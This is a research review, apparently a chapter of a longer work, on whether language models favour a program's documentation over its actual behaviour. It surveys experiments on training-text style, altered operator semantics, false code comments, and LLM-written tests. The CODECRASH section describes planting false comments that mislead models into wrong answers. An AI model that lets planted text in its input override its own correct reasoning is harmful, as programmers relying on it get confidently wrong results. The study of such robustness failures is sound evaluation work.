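Suppose that 40 training texts give the documented limit of export(limit), 1,000 rows, and 5 give the actual limit, 100 rows. Training pushes a model towards matching the proportions in its text, so a model that matched them exactly would give the documented limit a probability of 40/45, or 89%.

How often that model gives the documented answer also depends on how it picks an answer. If it draws answers in proportion to their probability, 100 divergences like this one would produce about 89 documented answers and 11 actual ones, an index of 0.78. If it always gives its most probable answer, the index is 1, and would be even with a majority of only 23 texts to 22. Chat models may come closer to always giving their most probable answer than their settings suggest. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions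 They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions can state a set of proportions correctly but fail to draw answers that match it.

The calculation gives every text equal weight, but a model might learn more from a reference page than a forum post, or more from a simple rule than an exception. Researchers have studied such differences with invented biographies and mathematics problems. None of these experiments used software documentation.

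### Formal and informal texts

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the style of a text matters when contradictory versions of the facts appear equally often. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two contradictory sets of facts about each person's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They presented the two sets in different styles. For example, Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012 in the newspaper-style biographies, and in Paris in 1803 in the novel-style ones. Each version appeared in five differently worded biographies.

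The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these biographies, which means that they continued the training of a finished model. They then gave it pairs of short statements, one from each version, and computed a preference score:

Pr(A, B) = (pairs in which version A is more probable than version B) / (all pairs)

A score of 50% means no preference.

| Version A | Version B | Pr(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
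| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |
| Good spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |

On average, the model favoured both formal styles over both informal ones and showed almost no preference within either group. But the size of the preference varied a lot with the type of fact. The model preferred the newspaper version to the social media version in 77.6% of the pairs about birth dates, but in only 52.5% of those about employers.

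If reference pages had the same advantage over issue threads that newspapers had over social media, a model that always gave the more probable version would score about 0.21 on the index when both versions appeared equally often. That is a real bias, but much smaller than a majority of 40 to 5 would produce. Issue threads also differ from social media posts, because many are careful reports with exact values and error messages, and nobody has measured how a model treats them.

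The results from the biographies give little reason to think that wording a question like a bug report would bring out the version from the bug reports. When Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the newspaper version still beat the novel version in 64.8% of pairs.

The size of the preference depends on the model and on what is being compared. Pythia-6.9B favoured newspapers over social media in 77.3% of pairs but good spelling over poor in only 53.3%. Two Chinese models, tested in Chinese, favoured newspapers over social media in 57.2% and 60.1% of pairs. Within the Pythia family, larger models had a stronger preference for newspaper style, so the effect might be greater in current models, which are far larger than any of these, though newer training methods might also have changed it.

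### Agreement with other texts

Li and colleagues proposed that style affects what models learn because models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the training data, and then learn more from those kinds when texts conflict.

To test this, they started biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from group A or group B. For some people, they added biographies with no source, which mostly supported group A's version. For the others, the training data contained only one biography from each group, with nothing to settle the disagreement. After training, the model favoured group A's version for this second set of people too, and did so more strongly when the unsourced biographies had been more one-sided. When their support was evenly split, the score stayed near 50%.

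In another version, the model learned to use a number instead of a name as the cue. Every biography cited the same newspaper, and the two groups differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000.

The same method could undo the preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared when newspaper and novel versions had equal support from other biographies, and it reversed when the novel versions had nine times as much support.

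If pretraining works the same way, it would usually favour documentation. Most statements in a manual are true, and plenty of code, tutorials and forum answers confirm them, so a model could learn that reference pages are dependable and apply this to the page about export. But this confirmation comes only from other text. A tutorial that copies the wrong limit from the manual still counts as agreement, because pretraining doesn't involve running the function to check.

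If forum answers and working code often contradict one project's manual, a model might also learn less from that manual than from other projects' manuals. Li and colleagues studied fine-tuning on synthetic biographies and acknowledge that they did not run the experiment in pretraining. Their result concerns what a model learns in its weights, whereas *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies which source a model follows when several are in its prompt.

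### Consistent errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models favour correct answers over wrong ones when both are written in the same style and appear equally often. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, all the errors for each type of problem came from a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

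Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with one wrong answer, and Krestnikov shows why that can mislead. Suppose half the training texts give the correct answer and the other half each contain one of ten equally common errors, and the model can't predict which error will appear. A model that only reproduces frequencies assigns a probability of 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single wrong answer, even though right and wrong answers are equally likely overall.

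The revised paper therefore adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong answer) over all possible wrong answers)

A model that reproduces frequencies now scores exactly 50%, however many forms the error can take.

At 86 million parameters, correct answers had a 59.0% share against random errors. The share would have been 77.6% if the correct answer had been compared only with the one error in the corpus. Smaller models showed no preference on this measure, partly because they assigned some probability to answers that never occurred in training. Models of a newer design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scored 54.5% to 56.8%.

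The 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8% against the consistent false rules, and the larger models scored between 49.3% and 50.7%. The models had learned the false mathematics about as well as the true mathematics. The one exception was a separate false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution. Against that rule, the 86-million-parameter model scored 55.6% in favor of the correct answer. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

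When models have no preference for either version, they usually favor the more frequent one. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models gave the false answer a higher probability on 72% of problems, and at 80% they did so on 90%. The wrong figure for export resembles this case, because every text that copies the manual gives the same number. The models also showed no preference for the original in a second test on Wikipedia paragraphs, where half the text had every "France" replaced with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo".

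The problem with comparing single answers also affects documentation bias, because a manual gives one figure while users describe what they saw in many ways. Suppose 20 texts give 1,000 and 20 contradict it. Of the contradicting texts, 8 give 100, 6 give 99 because the writers didn't count a header row, and 6 mention missing rows without giving a number. A model that reproduces these frequencies assigns a probability of 50% to 1,000 and only 20% to 100. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will repeat the manual every time, even though half the texts contradict it. So a score of 1 on the index would not show that the model had learned the documented version more strongly than all the contradicting accounts combined.

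### Tidy rules and odd exceptions

Specifications tend to be simpler than real behaviour, which is often full of exceptions, so models might learn specifications better. The title of Krestnikov's paper refers to a similar idea. A model can store the rules of algebra once and apply them to every problem, but it has to memorise random errors one at a time. Correct answers might then be easier to learn because they compress better.

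Krestnikov no longer presents compression as a demonstrated mechanism, after two experiments designed to demonstrate it failed to do so on the new measure, the correct answer's share. The first raised the number of false rules from one to two and chose between them at random for each problem. The correct answer then beat the sampled wrong one in 79% of pairs, up from 47%, which had looked like strong support for compression. But the correct answer's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second used false rules that required the model to store between 1 and 64 constants. If compression were responsible, the share should have risen as the false rule became longer, but at 86 million parameters it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

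A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than length. A digit in each problem determined which of ten offsets in a table was used to produce the false answer. A model with 474 million parameters could partly learn this pattern, and the correct answer's share was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the errors were random. The model may have become less confident about the arithmetic rather than switched to the false answers, and the correct answer was still more probable than the false one the table gave.

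It's hard to say what this implies for software. A cap of 100 is as simple as a cap of 1,000, so simplicity gives no reason to expect a model to learn one better than the other. Simplicity may matter more for the people-search service in *SilentProbe*. The simpler version is that its company-size filter works, but the actual behaviour depends on whether the caller writes the range with a comma or a hyphen.

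The tidy answer was true in the mathematics problems but may be false in software, so the tendency that gave correct mathematics a 59% share could give an inaccurate manual an advantage. However, a quirk is consistent, unlike a random error. The filter ignores hyphens every time, and a model that reads about this often enough could learn it as a rule.

No one has tested whether models learn a tidy specification more readily than irregular quirks. An experiment could use an invented library whose manual gives one rule for all its functions. Half the functions would break the rule in the same way, and the other half would break it in unrelated ways. The training data would include equal numbers of texts showing the documented and actual behaviour. If tidiness matters, the model should give the documented answer more often for the functions that break the rule in unrelated ways.

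### Typical, ideal and rational behaviour

Outside software, some studies have found that models describe the world as closer to an ideal than it is. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4 three separate questions about each of 500 quantities. For television, the questions were how many hours a day people watch on average, how many hours would be ideal, and how many hours a person watches. In 304 of the 444 usable cases (68%), the answer to the third question was on the ideal side of the model's own average, compared with about half expected by chance.

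A skewed average may explain some of that. A few people watch a great deal of television, which raises the average above what a typical person watches. The typical answer and the ideal would then both be lower than the average, even if neither influenced the other.

An experiment with an invented hobby called "glubbing" avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 the glubbing hours of 100 people, spread evenly around a mean of 45, with a grade next to each. The model's sample answers averaged 36.5 when lower hours earned better grades, and 46.7, a much smaller shift, when higher hours did. In both cases it correctly reported the average as about 45, so its samples shifted toward the hours with better grades even though it had the average right.

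Models showed the tendency before instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, and showed it more strongly afterward. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, 72.6% of answers fell on the ideal side before tuning and 77.7% after. Larger models also tended to show it more. The team's summary page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), lists the origin of the ideals as an open question, so the result doesn't show that the tendency comes from training text that describes how things ought to be.

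The method would apply to software better than the result does. A researcher could ask a model for the documented limit of export, how many rows users actually get, and how many rows export(1000) returns from a large table. A model that answers 1,000, 100 and 1,000 has learned about the 100-row cap but doesn't use it unless prompted. A model that answers 1,000 every time may never have learned about the cap.

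Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found a similar gap in predictions of human behaviour. They asked models to predict 9,831 choices that people had made between gambles in an earlier experiment. The rational option is the one with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $10 has an expected value of $5, so it is the rational choice over a certain $4, although many people would take the $4.

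When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational choice. The figure for people's actual choices was 0.48. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

They suggest a cause very close to the documentation hypothesis. Editing removes mistakes from books, articles and blog posts, so models may learn from a record of human thought that is more "perfect" than the real thing. They didn't test this, and one of their own results is evidence against it. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation with the rational choice was only 0.28, lower than people's. If edited text had taught the model that people are rational, its immediate answers should have shown it too. It seems more likely that the model predicted rational choices because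 it worked out the expected values and assumed that people would do the same.

Other evidence on rationality is mixed. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists experiments in which models came closer than people to the game-theoretic solution of the "beauty contest", a game in which players try to guess a fixed fraction of the average guess. But the models were playing the game themselves, and a model can play well without believing that people do. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models were more human-like on tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs.

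### The documented answer as the best guess

A model that showed documentation bias might still be answering as well as it could. If 95% of functions behave as documented, a model that always gives the documented answer will be right about 950 functions in 1,000. Knowing that the other 50 diverge doesn't help it, because it doesn't know which ones they are or what they do instead, and guessing would probably make it less accurate. Yet its index on those 50 functions would be 1, the highest possible score, so on this view the index measures a sensible policy only where that policy fails.

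The objection is right about a model that has read only the documentation. The model's errors are still a problem, because they occur exactly where the documentation and the software differ, which is where people most need another source. A programmer who checks the model's answer against the manual won't catch the error, because the manual contains it too.

Accuracy across all functions also overstates how well this policy works in practice, because people often consult a model when something has gone wrong. If they are ten times as likely to ask about a function that diverges, the 5% of functions that diverge will account for about 34% of the questions, and the documented answer will be right only 66% of the time. Someone who reports getting exactly 100 rows has also given evidence that a good guesser would use. Models don't always adjust to such evidence. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It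 Sees Succeed* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models kept acting on the familiar rules of the puzzle game Baba Is You after the rules had been changed.

The objection is much weaker when the training text included the actual behaviour. In the example, the 40 texts may all derive from one reference page, and copies of a page add almost no evidence beyond the page itself. The 5 threads may come from five people who each ran the function.

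Suppose the page alone makes the odds 19 to 1 that the limit is 1,000, and that each independent report is five times as likely if export really stops at 100 rows. Two reports would make the 100-row cap slightly more likely than not, since 5 × 5 is more than 19. Five would make the odds about 164 to 1 in favour of the cap. These numbers are invented too, and the reports would be weaker evidence if their authors had copied each other. A careful reader of the same 45 texts could therefore conclude that export stops at 100 rows, while a model that reproduces frequencies would give 1,000 a probability of 89%. Neither Li and colleagues nor Krestnikov tested whether models give less weight to copies than to independent reports.

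## Do models predict what code does or what it usually means?

A model doesn't always have to remember what a program does. If a prompt contains the code and settings of `export`, the model can work out the 100-row cap from them. What it learned from the manual then matters only if it interferes with that reasoning.

Researchers use output prediction to measure how well a model can tell what code does. They give the model a program and an input, ask for the output without letting it run anything, and compare its answer with the program's real output.

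### Output prediction in ordinary programs

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) used 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contest problems. One program takes a string of zeros and ones and counts the substrings that combine to 1 under a logical operation. For 00110, it loops five times and prints 9. For a string of 1,002 characters, it prints 251,502. Models must predict both outputs, and the values of some variables partway through the longer run and just after its loop ends.

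With extended reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted 93% of the outputs on short runs and 77% on longer ones, and correctly answered about 65% of the questions about variables. With reasoning set to the minimum, those figures fell to 46%, 33% and around 10%. The model evidently does much better when it can work through the code step by step.

Library code was much harder. On a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, the best result was 6 correct answers out of 120. One routine can't represent libraries in general, but *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) also found low scores on whole repositories, where the best model it tested correctly answered 37% of questions about what happens when a project's tests run.

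These scores don't show what a model relies on when it fails. In an ordinary program, + means addition, as it does in nearly all the code the model was trained on, so a correct answer could come from following the program's rules or from relying on the usual meaning. To tell the two apart, researchers need programs in which a familiar symbol means something else.

### Programs with altered rules

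*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, PLSemanticsBench. It uses a small language resembling C, and each prompt includes the language's complete formal rules, which define what every symbol does. The human-written programs use random strings as variable names, so the names give no hints. The language has no comments, so a misleading comment can't cause a wrong answer.

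The benchmark has two altered versions of the language. One swaps the meanings of familiar operators, exchanging plus with minus, multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", and "and" with "or". The other replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly ever appears in training text, and defines each letter in the rules.

Suppose x is 5, y is 2 and the program contains z = x + y. Under the swapped rules, execution goes like this:

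1. The rule for variables replaces x with 5, giving z = 5 + y.
2. The same rule replaces y with 2, giving z = 5 + 2.
3. The rule for + subtracts the second number from the first, giving z = 3.
4. The rule for assignment stores 3 in z.

A model that answers 7 has used the ordinary meaning of +. In the other version, an unfamiliar letter replaces + and the rules define that letter as addition, so 7 is correct.

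Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the rules by having them match formal rules to plain-English descriptions in a multiple-choice test. Most models were almost perfect, even with the swapped rules, and the weakest got about 80 to 90% right on the harder version. The models' later failures are therefore unlikely to come from misunderstanding the notation.

The team tested eleven models. Its abstract reports accuracy of up to 90% under standard rules, with falls of as much as 40 to 60 points under altered rules and in more complex programs. The detailed results vary far more than that. On short, human-written programs, some of the models predicted the final values of the variables with the following accuracy:

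| Model | Standard rules | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, told to reason step by step | 78% | 38% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93% | 72% | 21% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

### What the gap shows about priors

Both altered versions require a model to look up meanings in the rules, but the supplied meanings conflict with familiar ones only in the swapped version. o3-mini's score fell by 16 points with unfamiliar symbols and by 59 with swapped operators, so this conflict probably accounts for much of the difference. Most models did better on the unfamiliar version even though it changes more symbols, including the words for loops and conditions, and its programs take up more tokens. The comparison may therefore understate the effect of the conflict.

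The evidence is indirect, because we can't tell from accuracy what the wrong answers were. To confirm that the prior was responsible, researchers would need to count how many wrong answers matched the result under ordinary rules, just as the documentation-bias index counts documented answers.

A model may correctly interpret the rule that + means minus and still add, as a person might after years of using the ordinary sign, so the gap doesn't mean that the models treated the rules as false. Step-by-step reasoning didn't prevent these errors. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 29% to 75% under standard rules, but under swapped operators the model scored 4% without it and 3% with it. Each extra step may have given the model another chance to add where it should have subtracted.

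How strongly a model's prior affects its answer can also depend on how the prompt presents the alternative rules. The results in the table come from a notation called K, in which one rule can cover several small operations. When Thimmaiah and colleagues used a finer notation that spells out every step, QwQ 32B's accuracy with the same swapped operators dropped from 71% to 7%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro can override the usual meanings, at least in short programs. In longer programs, its accuracy fell and a gap appeared between conditions, which was absent in short ones. On automatically generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% under standard rules, 49% with unfamiliar symbols and 26% with swapped operators.

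The benchmark's lowest headline figure, 35%, has less to do with priors. It comes from a task in which models had to write out a program's whole execution trace, a step-by-step record of its state as it runs, and one wrong step made the answer wrong. Only four models ever got a trace right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 35% under both altered versions in the finer notation, but it scored only 32% under the standard rules, so the swapped operators evidently weren't what made the task hard for it. These were the simplest programs in the benchmark, with a median of about 20 steps, so the result doesn't show how models handle very long runs.

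### Valid and invalid programs

Writing out dozens of steps gives a model many chances to make mistakes unrelated to its priors. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked for a much shorter answer. Given the same language and rules, a model had to say whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it would stop, which rule the program broke.

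The team took 491 valid programs and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were dividing by zero, taking a remainder with zero as the divisor, using an undeclared variable, placing "break" outside a loop, and placing "continue" outside a loop. The tests covered only open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families.

On human-written programs, the result appears to contradict PLSemanticsBench. Swapped operators lowered accuracy by a median of 19 points, while unfamiliar symbols lowered it by 32. The choice of errors probably explains this. Of the five faults, swapping changes the symbol only for division by zero. Under the swapped rules, 3045 * 0 is a division by zero and stops the program, while 3045 / 0 is a harmless multiplication. Swapping leaves the signs for the other four faults unchanged, whereas the unfamiliar version also disguises "break", "continue" and the remainder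 sign.

Valid programs make up a sixth of the total, as does each type of fault. A model that ignored the swap would therefore miss the division errors but could still score about 83%. The three best models scored between 71% and 81% with swapped operators, compared with 97% to 99% under standard rules. These scores don't rule out that the models hardly used the swapped rules.

Two of these three models did better with unfamiliar symbols than with swapped ones, as in PLSemanticsBench. When the rules were in K notation, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 98% with unfamiliar symbols and 77% with swapped operators. The median shows the opposite pattern, and weaker models account for much of that, perhaps because they struggled to look up so many new symbols.

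### Ordinary bugs

Programmers rarely, if ever, make + mean minus, although some languages allow it. Bugs are a more natural example of code that doesn't do what it appears to do. For *THROWBENCH*, Prenner and Robbes (2025) collected 2,466 short programs in Python, Java, C# and Ruby, most of which crash on a given input. They gave models the program, the input and a list of possible exceptions (the named errors a running program can raise), and asked which one would occur, if any.

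One of the Python programs is meant to check whether a string follows a pattern. It turns the string into a list of characters, removes two of them, and then calls islower() on the list to check that the rest are lower case. Python strings have that function but lists don't, so the program crashes. A reader who relies on the code's apparent purpose could easily miss this.

Six code models with 7 to 34 billion parameters had F1 scores ranging from 19% for CodeLlama to 38% for Qwen2.5 Coder. F1 combines the share of a model's predictions that were right with the share of actual outcomes it found. These models are well behind current ones. The overall score also doesn't separate predicting that a broken program will run, which may mean that the model relied on the program's purpose, from naming the wrong exception, which means that it detected a problem but misidentified it.

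Library calls test the hypothesis more directly, because the model usually can't see the library's code and has to rely on what it has learned. *CODESENSE* (Roy, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the results of single statements in code from 744 real projects. Library calls and arithmetic were the hardest, even when the call was to a common library like Python's math module. Adding the function's definition to the prompt didn't help much. Knowing what a function is for evidently wasn't enough to work out its result, so a wrong prediction about a library call isn't necessarily a sign of documentation bias.

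### Newer models

There appear to be no published PLSemanticsBench scores for models from late 2026. The nearest result concerns logic puzzles. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can apply a particular meaning of the word "not" when the prompt names it. The meaning can decide the answer, as in these four rules:

- a is true if b is true.
- b is true if c is not true.
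- c is true if d is not true.
- d is true if b is not true.

Whether a is true depends on how we treat the last three rules, which form a circle with no consistent solution. Logicians have several established ways to do this. The answer is no under one, yes under another, and undefined under a third, while under a fourth the calculation never ends.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly when the prompt named the treatment to use. When it named none, the two models agreed with each other on all 120 programs, following a policy that matched none of the four treatments. So they had a default policy but could follow a different one when the prompt named it. Three smaller open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the treatment.

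This suggests that the best models may be having less of the difficulty seen in PLSemanticsBench, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's results hinted. But this conflict was easier in one respect, because the models may have learned all four treatments from the research literature in training, whereas very little text uses + to mean minus. The main test also used programs of only one size. Gemini had trouble with swapped operators mostly in long programs, so perfect scores at one size don't rule out the same problem in these models.

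### From operators to documentation

Models in these experiments keep giving a conventional answer that is wrong for the program in front of them, but this shouldn't be taken as evidence for documentation bias, which would mean believing a manual over the software. In PLSemanticsBench, models do almost the reverse. The formal rules in the prompt are a correct specification, and a model that reads + as addition is following something it learned in training instead of those rules.

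Models can learn that + means addition from code as well as from documentation. Manuals define it that way, and in nearly all programs, + adds when applied to numbers. Because documentation and code agree, a model's preference for addition can't show which it learned more from.

The strength of a prior, once a model has learned it, is the part that applies to the hypothesis. If a model has learned that export returns up to 1,000 rows, it might keep giving that figure even when it can see code that sets the cap at 100. A prior could also work against documentation. If forum posts had taught the model that export stops at 100, it might ignore a manual that says 1,000, or a new manual that correctly says the cap is gone. Which error occurs depends on what the model learned first, and output prediction can't show what that was.

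### The missing test

A direct test would be to ask models about real cases where software behaves differently from its documentation, without letting them look anything up, and count how often they give the documented behavior and how often the actual behavior. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest test of this question is the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which has 100 questions whose answers come from documentation and 528 whose answers come from code, all about the same ten Python projects. Closed-book, the four models averaged 0.629 on the documentation questions and 0.500 on the code questions. Every model did better on the documentation questions, by 0.115 to 0.154.

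One would expect that if models remember documentation better than implementation, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that implementation details are harder to recall. But the two sets of questions aren't matched for difficulty, and the code questions may simply be harder. An AI agent wrote the answers to the code questions after searching the source files, under instructions to follow the code at least one level deeper than the documentation does and to include facts the documentation leaves out. It wrote the documentation answers in one go from the documentation alone.

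The benchmark also excludes the questions that would be most useful for testing documentation bias. An automatic check compared the answer to each code question with the documentation and dropped the question if the two seriously contradicted each other.

Many of the famous quirks that programmers have collected over the years wouldn't work in such a test, because the software is doing what its specification says. In JavaScript, "5" + 2 gives the text "52", but "5" - 2 gives the number 3. This surprises beginners, but the language's specification, ECMAScript, requires it. *WatChat* (2024), a system that explains such surprises, models JavaScript's type conversions by implementing part of that specification. A model that answers "52" is right about both the specification and the software, so the question can't separate knowledge of one from knowledge of the other.

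Even when a famous quirk does contradict the documentation, a model may have read about the actual behaviour in hundreds of posts. It could score close to −1 on the index for such quirks and still repeat the manual for a function like export, whose cap appears in one thread. Maintainers may also have since documented the quirk, which would remove the divergence.

A better test would include divergences that few people have discussed. The confirmed bugs that Duan and colleagues found in Python libraries are one possible source. Since developers have fixed most of them, each question would have to include the affected version. One question could be whether SciPy's i0 function returns a finite number or infinity for an input of 713 in that version.

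Researchers could then count the public threads about each divergence and see how the index changes with that number, using correctly documented functions as a comparison. If lopsided training text causes documentation bias, the index should fall as the number of threads grows. If the index stays the same, the cause is more likely to be a general tendency to assume that software works as intended.

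## When documentation and code are both in view, which does a model follow?

Programmers who ask a model about a function often paste in both its code and its docstring. If the docstring of `export` gives the limit as 1,000 rows but the code stops at 100, the model's answer depends on which one it follows.

Two groups of experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether models follow documentation or code. When researchers ask what a program outputs, false comments mislead models that could have worked out the answer from the code. When they ask what a program should do, models treat faults in the code as intended behaviour.

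### False comments

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) added false text to Python functions and asked models to predict the output. They first removed any existing comments, and they ran each altered program to check that it still worked. Of the 1,279 questions, 800 concern short functions that a language model wrote, and 479 concern people's solutions to LeetCode programming problems.

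Some of the added comments made general false claims, for example that a loop had no effect. Others gave a wrong answer to the question itself, such as "The return value is 3" for a function that returns 2. The team also put general false claims in print statements, which don't change what a function returns. Seventeen models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, lost the following accuracy on average, in percentage points:

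| False text | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| General comments | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| General claims in print statements | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| Comment with a wrong answer | 11.1 | 4.6 |

In one of GPT-4o's errors, false comments overrode a correct calculation. The function starts with an empty dictionary, a Python structure that pairs keys with values, then goes through three groups of numbers and adds each number as a key. An input containing 1 and 2 therefore produces a dictionary with two entries. According to the comments, adding the numbers had no effect and the function always returned an empty dictionary.

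GPT-4o traced the code step by step and reached the correct result, but then contradicted those steps by concluding that the additions had no effect. The steps never mentioned the comments, so a programmer reading them would have struggled to see what caused the error. Such errors were fairly rare for GPT-4o, whose accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 92% to 87% when the code had general false comments.

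Some of the average loss may come from clutter. Useless code with no false description lowered the models' scores by 6.5 points when they answered directly, and the benchmark has no condition with true comments of similar length. But clutter can't explain why a short comment giving a wrong answer lowered scores by 11 points.

Telling models to ignore the comments did little unless the models also reasoned step by step. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step on the LeetCode questions, general false comments lowered its accuracy from 92% to 70%, and the instruction raised it to 82%. When it answered directly, the comments lowered its accuracy from 68% to 40%, and the instruction raised it to 42%.

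Lam and colleagues also tested three models with built-in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 3 points with general comments and even less with wrong answers. OpenAI's o3-mini did much worse with wrong answers, and more reasoning didn't help. On the LeetCode questions, it lost 20 points at its low reasoning setting and 28 at its high one. QwQ 32B usually coped, but on four questions it got stuck second-guessing itself. On one of them, it had already calculated the correct output but ended by repeating "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

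### Comments that help

A comment that contradicts the code can also be the most useful text in the prompt. For example, a Python function whose only line is `return sorted(list)` is correct if it should distinguish capital letters from lower-case ones, but has a bug if it should ignore case. The code alone doesn't show which behavior was intended, but a comment can.

In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026) trained two older code models, CodeT5+ and DeepSeek-Coder, to repair faulty Java methods with and without comments. The models were up to three times as accurate when both the training data and the methods to be repaired had comments. Including comments only in the methods to be repaired also helped, and training with comments did not reduce accuracy on methods that had none.

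The comments were unusually good. Fewer than a fifth of the original methods had comments, and many of those comments were poor, so Vitale and colleagues had a language model write five for each method, based on its repaired version. These covered what the method does, how it works, why it exists, how to use it, and what conditions it must meet.

Some of these comments, then, described the faulty code incorrectly, as did the ones that misled GPT-4o. They helped here because the task was to make the code match them. They may also have revealed part of the fix, since comments on how the method works influenced the models' output most. The threefold gain is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a typical project's comments would provide.

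### Tests for faulty code

Writing a test requires deciding what the program should do. The part of a test that states the correct result is called the test oracle. For export, it might be the line that checks whether export(1000) returns 1,000 rows from a large table. If export is faulty and a model takes the expected number from its code, the test will pass and the fault will remain.

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) gave models a Java method, a test and a proposed expected result, and asked whether the result was correct. They used methods from 24 projects and made faulty versions by introducing small changes. The correct result stayed the same, so a model that judged by the intended behaviour should have accepted it equally often in both cases. The original models are now old, but a later revision added GPT-5 mini. The table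 gives the share of correct results that each model accepted:

| Model | Correct code | Faulty code | Correct code with docstring | Faulty code with docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39% | 31% | 45% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 45% | 54% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43% | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| Codestral | 71% | 62% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81% | 62% | 83% | 64% |

Every model accepted fewer correct results when the code was faulty. In one case, a model rejected the correct value, Java's largest integer, on the grounds that the method should return −2, a value it took from the faulty code. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern even when warned that the code might contain a bug.

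The docstring columns come closest to a direct test of documentation against code. Adding the docstring raised acceptance about equally for correct and faulty code, so the gap between them hardly changed. The docstring evidently didn't keep the fault from misleading the models, perhaps because many docstrings probably don't mention the detail that the fault altered.

The low scores on correct code have a separate cause. When Konstantinou and colleagues asked for reasons, a model often replied that the expected result was right but too vague to be a useful check. The difference between the scores on correct and faulty code is therefore more informative than either score alone.

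Two of the same researchers then studied models that write both the code and the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to solve Python problems from written descriptions. From the solutions that ran but gave wrong results, they chose the hardest fault to detect for each problem. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

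The model was given the problem's description in both cases, so the faulty code seems to have made its tests follow the description less closely. But even without the code, the tests missed three quarters of the faults. The faults were hard by design, and a model that misinterpreted the description when it wrote the code may have made the same mistake when it wrote the tests.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis studied larger, established projects in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026). They added small faults to 145 past pull requests from SciPy, pandas and the quantum-computing library Qiskit, and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote regression tests, which are meant to catch later changes that break existing behaviour. They gave it the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from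 after it, but never the correct version.

Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault: they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. The others passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

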